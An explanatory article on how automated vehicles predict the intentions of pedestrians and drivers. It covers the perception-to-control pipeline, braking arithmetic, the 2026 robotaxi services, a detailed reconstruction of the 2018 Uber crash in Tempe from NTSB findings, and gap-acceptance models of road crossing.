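# Predicting the intentions of pedestrians and drivers in automated driving, and how it has failed

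## What intention prediction does in an automated vehicle

Intention prediction means estimating what nearby pedestrians, cyclists and drivers aim to do next, so that an automated vehicle can adjust its speed and path before they do it. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without continuous human control, makes these estimates. Engineers call the vehicle making the predictions the ego vehicle, and any person or vehicle whose movement it has to predict a road user. Human drivers make such estimates all the time, mostly without noticing. A driver who sees a child run after a ball releases the accelerator before the child reaches the road. An ADS has to reach a similar result by calculation, several times a second, for every road user in range, and there may be dozens at a busy junction.

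### From sensor readings to braking

An automated driving system (ADS) is usually described as a chain of stages, each of which works on the output of the one before. Built In, a technology trade publication, gives a short version of the chain for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company: the software identifies objects, locates the vehicle on a map, predicts how other road users are likely to move, and controls steering, braking and acceleration. A fuller list of stages is detection, tracking, classification, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a woman walks up to the kerb about 35 metres ahead of an automated vehicle on a city street.

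Detection establishes that something is there. Waymo divides this work among three sensors, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures velocity and still works in heavy rain or fog. For the woman at the kerb, the result is a box with a position and a size, which contains almost nothing about where she is going. Radar measures only the speed at which she approaches or recedes, so it captures little of her movement as she walks across the vehicle's path.

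Tracking links each new box around the pedestrian to the previous one and stores the sequence. The system estimates her velocity from this history. If each position is off by about 10 centimetres and readings arrive ten times a second, a velocity computed from just two readings is off by about 1.4 metres per second, which is walking pace. The tracker therefore has to use a longer history, which steadies the estimate but delays detection of her stopping or starting.

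Classification, which many systems do together with detection, labels the object as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car and so on. The next stage, prediction, uses this label because different classes move differently; a pedestrian, unlike a car, can turn on the spot. Prediction's dependence on the earlier stages was at issue in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

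Prediction then produces a forecast of one future path, or of several with probabilities. For the woman it might give, to use illustrative numbers, 60% to her stopping at the kerb, 30% to her crossing ahead of the vehicle and 10% to her turning and walking on along the pavement. The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, has to find an action that is tolerable in all three cases. It might slow the vehicle from 25 to 16 mph, which cuts the distance it would need to stop from about 16 metres to about 6. Control turns that choice into brake pressure and steering angle. By then new sensor readings have arrived, and the whole calculation runs again.

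In current systems these stages are tasks more than separate programs. Waymo says the early industry built specialised modules, one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turns green, and that this arrangement became unmaintainable as it grew. The company now uses fewer, larger models, but prediction is still an identifiable output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that generates paths for the automated vehicle and predicts the behaviour of other road users, and a separate layer that checks each path before the vehicle follows it.

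### Intention, action and path

An intention is what a road user aims to do next, such as cross, yield or turn. An action is something the person observably does, such as stepping off the kerb or releasing a brake pedal. A path is the series of positions the person occupies over time. Sensors can record actions and paths, but the system has to infer intentions from them and from the surroundings.

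Inferring intention is uncertain because the same movement can fit several intentions. A woman who slows down as she walks toward the kerb may mean to cross as soon as the vehicle has passed, or to cross in front of it because she thinks it will stop. She may also be looking for a bus or about to get into a parked car. A driver who slows before a junction may be about to turn or give way, or may be looking for a parking space. One intention can also lead to many paths. A person who has firmly decided to cross can walk, run, cut the corner diagonally or wait ten seconds first.

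Probability theory gives this a compact form. Write *i* for an intention and *o* for everything the system has observed. Then

P(*i* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *i*) × P(*i*)

The probability of an intention, given the observations, is proportional to how likely the observations would be under that intention, multiplied by how common the intention was beforehand. If people who intend to wait and people who intend to cross slow down near the kerb equally often, seeing someone slow down doesn't change the estimate, and the system is left with its starting assumption about how people behave at that sort of place. A movement changes the estimate only if it is more likely under one intention than the other, and the most informative movement, the step into the road, comes last.

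The forecast of the path then adds up the possibilities:

P(path | *o*) = Σ P(path | *i*, *o*) × P(*i* | *o*)

with the sum running over the intentions. Not every predictor computes these terms separately. Many go from observations to paths in one step and leave the intention implicit. But the sum explains why a forecast usually needs more than one mode, a mode being one of several distinct futures, such as "waits" or "crosses". Suppose a predictor must give a single path and learns to keep its average error small. For a woman who is equally likely to stand still or to walk out at 1.4 metres per second, it will put her about 2 metres into the road after 2.8 seconds. That is the average of the two futures, and she will be there in neither of them. A forecast with two modes keeps the futures apart and says how probable each one is.

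### Why the vehicle cannot wait and see

An automated vehicle has to predict intentions because it needs time and distance to stop, so it cannot wait to brake until someone is in its lane. At 25 mph, it covers 11.2 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it takes 11.2 / 4 = 2.8 seconds to stop and travels 11.2² / (2 × 4), or about 16 metres, in that time.

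Now let the woman step off the kerb when the vehicle is 22 metres from the line on which she will cross. She walks at 1.4 metres per second and has 1.4 metres to go before she reaches the strip of road that the vehicle will pass over, so she is in its way one second later. Allow 0.3 seconds for the system to process what its sensors register and for the brakes to act. What the vehicle then has to do depends on when it responds:

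| Moment of response | Distance left when the brakes act | Deceleration needed to stop before her line |
|---|---|---|
| One second before she steps off | 29.8 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| As she steps off | 18.6 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| When she enters the vehicle's path | 7.4 m | 8.4 m/s² |

The last figure is about the most that good tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, and more than they can deliver on a wet road. A vehicle that responded at that moment and braked at the ordinary 4 m/s² would still be travelling at 8.1 metres per second, or 18 mph, when it reached her path. If the vehicle predicts that she will cross one second before she moves, it only needs to slow gently. In many encounters it does not need to stop, because a person walking across will often have cleared the lane before the slowing vehicle arrives.

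The same arithmetic sets a minimum for the prediction horizon, how far into the future a forecast reaches. At 25 mph, the horizon must cover the 2.8 seconds of braking and the delay before it, a little over 3 seconds in total. At 45 mph, braking alone takes 5 seconds and 50 metres. But a longer horizon also brings more uncertainty. Even without a change of mind, someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second can be anywhere within about 4 metres after three seconds and within 7 metres after five.

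### Two kinds of error

A predictor of crossings can miss a crossing or predict one that does not happen. A miss may result in a death. Each false alarm does less harm, but sudden braking may throw a passenger forward or cause a following driver to run into the back of the vehicle. A vehicle that stops for everyone standing near a kerb also obstructs the street and may never get through a crowded one.

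Let *M* be the harm from a miss, meaning a failure to slow for someone who crosses in the vehicle's way, let *F* be the harm from slowing needlessly, and let *p* be the probability that the person will cross. Slowing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a needless slowing, the threshold is about 1%. A vehicle may therefore be right to slow for someone who will almost certainly stay where she is, and her staying does not show that the decision was a mistake.

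Because few people near a kerb step into the road, even an accurate predictor can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 people near a kerb step out in front of the vehicle, a predictor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 95 people who cross and 495 who do not. About five in six alarms are false, and the predictor still misses five crossings. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better prediction reduces both. To a degree, so does a graded response, in which the vehicle eases off when the probability of crossing is low and brakes firmly when it is high. Driving more slowly near people also helps, since it makes a miss less harmful and lets the vehicle decide later.

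### A judgement about strangers

An automated vehicle generally has no record of how a particular pedestrian crosses roads, such as whether she tends to be cautious or hurried. Its starting assumptions have to come from data on other people in other places, and it has only a few seconds of her behaviour to correct them.

The pedestrian and the vehicle also have no agreed code. A glance has no fixed meaning, unlike an indicator or a brake light. If the woman at the kerb looks at the vehicle, she may be waiting for it to pass or may have concluded that it will stop for her. Even the meaning of a formal gesture depends on its setting. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. It says it uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, to help make sense of such scenes, but that these models are too slow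 for real-time control. Faster parts of the system presumably handle the woman at the kerb, who may be in the road within a second.

An automated vehicle also can't undo an error and try again. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a physical system has no refresh button and that its makers have to deal with the consequences of an error. He was arguing against competitors' designs, so he had an interest in saying this, but it applies equally to Waymo's own vehicles.

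The hardest difference to deal with is that the vehicle's response to a prediction can change what the person does. If the vehicle slows because a pedestrian might cross, she may take the slowing as an invitation and cross, though she had meant to wait. If it keeps its speed, she may stay back, though she had meant to go. A recording shows only her response to what the vehicle did, so if it braked and she stayed on the kerb, nobody can tell from the recording whether she would have stepped out had it driven on. This also affects testing. Waymo considers replayed traffic insufficient for evaluating its system because the recorded road users don't react to the vehicle being tested, and it relies on simulations in which they do. How far such a simulation can be trusted depends on how well it predicts people's reactions, which is the same problem the vehicle faces on the road.

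### Driverless services in late 2026

Automated vehicles now make these judgements in ordinary traffic in a number of cities. Waymo has the largest service in the United States. Quartz (2026) listed eleven cities in July, from Phoenix and San Francisco to Atlanta and Orlando, and four more (San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver) where rides were at first for employees only. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), gave a total of 15 cities in early November, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, gave 13 operating areas two weeks later. Las Vegas and Denver would account for the difference if they had not yet opened to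 the public.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has barred Waymo's vehicles from California freeways since 11 November, and the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Most of the incidents involved closed construction zones, but in one, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding traffic back. It seems to have failed either to infer what the officers were doing or to plan for it.

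Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In November it began offering rides in Santa Monica to employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla's Robotaxi service operates in parts of six metropolitan areas, with a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays the trade site Electrek. The same article reports that the service had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. As of 23 October, the California DMV's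 official list (2026) included Tesla among the companies with a permit to test with a driver.

Outside the United States, Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go brand provides fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai. Its total of 30 cities includes places where it is still testing, such as London.

The systems behind these services differ. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps, and its models produce explicit objects and predictions that a separate layer can check. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole, from sensor data to the vehicle's path or controls, and it need not contain a separate prediction step. The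 vehicle still has to slow for the woman at the kerb, but its model may produce no forecast of her movements that an engineer could inspect afterwards.

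## Tracking and classification before prediction: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Its automated driving system had separate steps for detection, tracking, classification and prediction. From the system's records, investigators could reconstruct how it had classified her and which path it had predicted, in places to a tenth of a second.

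The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental ADS. Shortly before 10 pm it was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* has more on the software.

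The problem began with how the software processed the sensors' detections. The sensors themselves do not seem to have failed. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the ADS reported no faults during the trip.

### Three rules for turning a class into a path

Uber's software put every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. It then gave most objects a goal, in effect an assumed intention. For example, it usually gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its past positions, to generate several possible paths, and revised them with each new reading. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the automated driving system changed its plan.

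The NTSB describes three design rules that could defeat this process:

- When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path.
- An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated its current position as fixed and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless that position lay directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk had no explicit goal.

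Software can have a reason to discard an object's history when its classification changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle", because the tracker may have joined two different objects by mistake, and a velocity computed from their combined positions would be wrong. But without a history the software has no usable velocity until several more readings arrive, and if the classification changes often enough, it never has one. Uber's system still detected Herzberg until the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes a different failure in a later crash, in which Cruise's robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian when another car struck them.

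### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB drew up a timeline from the data that the ADS had recorded. It lists every change in Herzberg's classification and in her predicted path:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
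| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar had estimated a speed for the object 5.6 seconds before impact, but the ADS treated the lidar's detection at 5.2 seconds as a new object with no history. For the next second it classified the object as "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was, while Herzberg walked on through the area where two left-turn lanes begin. When the class changed to "vehicle", the object again had no history, and the forecast remained static. The software predicted movement only after keeping that class for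 another 0.3 seconds, and it got the direction wrong, forecasting that she would travel up the left lane, which she had just entered on foot.

The loss of tracking history only partly explains the wrong forecasts. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her continuously as a bicycle, so it could build up about a second of history. From 2.5 seconds onward, it still forecast that she would ride along the left lane. The NTSB says that this forecast used both her history and her assigned goal. It doesn't say how much weight each had, but the goal evidently outweighed the history. In the notation of the previous section, if the starting probability *P*(*i*) of crossing is zero for a bicycle in a travel lane, then *P*(*i* | *o*) stays zero however far across the road the bicycle moves, and a longer history would not correct the forecast.

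At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's classification back to "other". She was now partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to steer round her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a static object, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car toward where she was heading. Three-tenths of a second later, the software classified her as a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer round her.

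The ADS had slowed the car slightly by then, but only because the car was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Jaywalking in Uber's design

The NTSB's statements about people who cross away from a crosswalk seem to conflict. The agency says in its comments on the timeline that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. But in its description of path prediction, it says the software might predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity if it continually detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian.

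Both statements can be true because a forecast can rest on a goal or on a velocity. Software that assigns a pedestrian the goal of crossing can predict the crossing before it starts, but Uber's software could do this only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could only extend a movement it had already measured. It would not have predicted that a woman standing at the kerb would step out, but it might have forecast the rest of her crossing once she was walking, if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough. The NTSB interprets the design this way in its analysis, which says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and relied instead on consistent tracking and classification. The software could not use that fallback for Herzberg because its classification of her was never consistent and was never "pedestrian".

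The NTSB's analysis places the limitation in the goals the system assigned to pedestrians, not in its ability to classify them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, said that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB invites this misreading earlier, when it says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

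Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing. The company trained operators for such encounters, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course. A decorative brick surface on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law, but a planner has to handle illegal crossings as well as legal ones.

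### One second without braking

When the ADS detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, another part of the design kept it from braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate of change of deceleration, so its limit determined how quickly braking could build up.

In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second, which was called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard remained, the ADS calculated whether braking within its two limits would prevent the crash. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

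Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern was legitimate. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber, though the figures don't show how many of those followed unnecessary braking. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objects to combining the delay with the rule against braking to make a crash less severe.

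The combination works badly because a car that does not brake for a second gets a second closer to the obstacle. If stopping already required more than 7 m/s² when the suppression began, it requires even more when the suppression ends, unless the obstacle has moved or never existed. For a real obstacle that stayed in the way, the system would therefore almost always slow the car gradually, and only the operator could brake hard.

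The system also did not alert the operator when the one-second suppression began. According to the NTSB, it alerted her when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds and about 3.5 metres before impact. IEEE Spectrum instead reported that the system alerted her and handed back control at the start of the suppression. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had started before she touched the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

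### What the delay cost

The recorded speeds make it possible to work out how hard the car would have had to brake at each stage. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a constant deceleration of *v*² / 2*d*. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 243 feet, or 74.1 metres, from the impact point and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 metres per second. That gives

20.0² / (2 × 74.1) = 2.7 m/s²

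which is ordinary braking.

For 1.2 seconds before impact, the distance has to come from the speeds. The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph over the next second, which means that it covered about 18.7 metres, and it covered another 3.5 metres or so in the last 0.2 seconds. The total is roughly 22.3 metres. From 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, stopping in that distance needed

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) = 8.4 m/s²

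The same method fills in the moments between:

| Seconds before impact | Forecast at that moment | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | None | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, continuing along the left lane | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, static | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, static | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

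These values assume that the brakes act at once and at full strength. Tempe police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. So even at 1.2 seconds the car could in theory have stopped in time, but a delay of 0.3 seconds would have raised the required deceleration to about 11 m/s², more than the car could achieve.

Uber's limit on jerk meant that the car had to start braking earlier to stop in time. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the limit of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, which was more time than the car had left when the ADS recognised the emergency. To stop within both limits, the car would have had to begin braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the ADS was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

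The limit on jerk also restricted how much the car could have slowed by braking 1.2 seconds before impact without action suppression. If its braking had built up at the permitted 5 m/s³, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph. At 20 m/s³, with the same ceiling of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. Removing action suppression would have helped only modestly unless Uber also let the brakes build up faster. With a correct forecast two or three seconds earlier, the emergency rules would not have mattered.

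The car didn't need to stop completely to avoid Herzberg. She was most of the way across its path when it hit her, slightly toward the passenger side. If the car had arrived a little later, it might have passed behind her, and the easiest way to delay it would have been to brake early and gently.

### Uber's changes and its own re-simulation

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then Uber had changed each of the design features described above. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber removed action suppression, allowed the ADS to brake even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

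NTSB investigators asked Uber what difference the changes would have made in Tempe. Uber ran the simulation itself, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

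The result is plausible, since a stop from 88 metres takes only about 2.3 m/s², but it is weak evidence about the new software in general. Uber had an interest in the outcome, and its engineers already knew the one case they were testing. The September version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't separate the effect of retaining the tracking history from that of, say, a better classifier. Replaying a single true hazard also provides no evidence about false alarms.

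Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for nonexistent emergencies had not increased after it removed action suppression, but this evidence comes from driving at up to 25 mph. A car at that speed needs far less distance to stop than one at 45 mph, the speed of the Tempe tests, so it should meet fewer situations that require extreme braking. Whether false alarms would have increased at the higher speed remained unknown.

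### The operator and the safety driver's task

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The prediction failure does not appear in the statement of probable cause.

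The reasoning is that a system under development will make errors, so its developer must provide other ways to prevent a crash. The NTSB does list the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path among its findings, but it describes this as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

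Darkness does not adequately explain the failure to notice Herzberg. The road had working street lights, and the dashboard video, in which she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, makes it look darker than it was. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer at the wheel of the car could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It calculated that full braking begun within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site would have stopped the car in time. That figure is probably cautious, because the calculation seems to deduct the whole 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in that time.

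Vasquez had already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research in which people monitoring automation became worse at noticing its failures when those failures were rare, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber's emergency design depended on this kind of monitoring, but an operator who has watched the system handle the same road dozens of times is a poor substitute for automatic braking, particularly if no alarm alerts her.

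Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then combined the two jobs, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew of the problem. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

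### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo's own collision-warning and emergency-braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulation, a warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop.

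Volvo, like Uber, was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Its system was also designed to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that 1.4 seconds before impact. However, an independent test also suggests that the standard system could have helped. The British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The NTSB was more cautious than Volvo, concluding that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

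In the simulation, Volvo's system identified a collision course from 50 metres away, about 2.5 seconds before impact, whereas Uber's ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. But Volvo's system used most of that lead to warn the driver, and began braking just 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's ADS recognised the danger. Even braking that starts this late can prevent a crash or make it much less severe, provided nothing delays or limits it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on whose braking commands would take priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on.

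### Recommendations and court cases

The NTSB (2019) sent its six recommendations in letters on 11 December. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. At the hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt had told the rest of the industry, "You do not have to have the crash first," Transport Topics reported.

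None of the recommendations sets a standard for prediction. The NTSB acknowledged that a uniform measure of how well an ADS detects, classifies and predicts would be difficult to develop, and instead proposed reviewing each developer's safeguards as a whole. An agency could carry out such a review without knowing how to score predictions, and might well have noticed that Uber relied on a single operator to handle emergencies.

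NHTSA (2020) replied formally in March. But according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the self-assessments are still voluntary, NHTSA does not evaluate them, and many contain little useful safety information. The NTSB has closed its recommendation to Uber, which has since sold its self-driving division to another developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* describes how states continue to regulate automated vehicles in various ways, with limited guidance from NHTSA.

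The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (ABC15, *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*).

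## How pedestrians and drivers settle who goes first

Anyone who crosses a road away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe, has to judge whether there is time to cross before the next vehicle arrives. Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance, and the term also covers a driver's decision to turn across oncoming traffic or merge into a stream of traffic. The gap is the time until the approaching vehicle reaches the place where the two paths meet. An ADS can use data on which gaps people tend to accept to estimate how likely someone is to step out in front of it.

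### The gap a pedestrian needs

A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second takes 5 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. If she wants 1.5 seconds to spare, she needs a gap of 6.5 seconds. A car at 45 km/h covers 12.5 metres per second, so it must be at least 81 metres away (12.5 × 6.5) when she sets off.

People do not all switch from waiting to crossing at the same gap. They walk at different speeds, want different margins and misjudge how fast cars are going. A logistic model turns the sharp limit into a gradual one:

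P(cross | *g*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*g* − *g*₀)))

Here *g* is the gap in seconds, and *g*₀ is the critical gap, at which crossing and waiting are equally likely. The constant *k* sets how quickly the probability of crossing rises around that point. With a critical gap of 6.5 seconds and an illustrative *k* of 1.5 per second, 10% of people would accept a gap of 5 seconds and 90% would accept one of 8 seconds.

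Pedestrians respond to a car's distance as well as to the time it will take to arrive, and this can mislead them when the car is fast. A pedestrian who has learned that 81 metres is enough would be wrong about a car at 60 km/h, which covers that distance in 4.9 seconds, slightly less than she needs to cross. Some people may reason about braking instead. Pedestrians in China interviewed for *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) said they paid more attention to whether the driver could still brake safely before the zebra crossing. To stop within a gap of *g* seconds, a car at speed *v* must decelerate at *v* / (2*g*), so a pedestrian who thinks about braking would demand a longer gap from a faster car, while one who goes by distance would accept a shorter one.

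*Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions* (Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues, 2021) points out two limits of existing logistic models. They predict whether a pedestrian will accept a gap but not when she will set off, and they do not cover vehicles that slow to let her cross. An ADS needs a model that does both. Timing matters because a pedestrian who accepts a gap of 6.5 seconds but hesitates for 1.5 seconds has used up her whole margin.

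### Gathering evidence before stepping out

Psychologists have long used evidence-accumulation models to describe simple laboratory choices, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In these models a person gathers noisy evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a boundary. Pekkanen and colleagues applied the idea to crossing a road:

d*A*/d*t* = *s*(*t*) − *αA*(*t*) + noise

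*A* is the evidence gathered so far in favour of crossing, and the pedestrian steps out when *A* reaches the boundary. The input *s*(*t*) is what she sees at time *t*, positive when the situation favours crossing and negative when it does not. The constant *α* makes old evidence fade.

The input starts from the time to arrival, *τ*, which is the vehicle's distance *D* divided by its speed *v*. Pekkanen and colleagues then add weighted terms for distance, for deceleration and for any display on the vehicle that announces it is giving way. The deceleration term uses the rate at which *τ* changes. At constant speed, *τ* falls by one second every second. If the vehicle brakes at a rate *a*, *τ* falls more slowly, and the difference is

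d*τ*/d*t* + 1 = *aD* / *v*²

This quantity equals 0.5 when the braking is just enough to stop the vehicle at the pedestrian's line. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 1.25 m/s² to stop there, and 1.25 × 40 / 100 = 0.5. If it brakes at only 0.6 m/s², the value is 0.24, and the car will reach her unless it brakes harder later. The car's movement is therefore evidence of what the driver intends. *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles et al., 2019) distinguishes the judgement of whether the pedestrian can cross before the vehicle arrives from the judgement of whether the vehicle is yielding to her.

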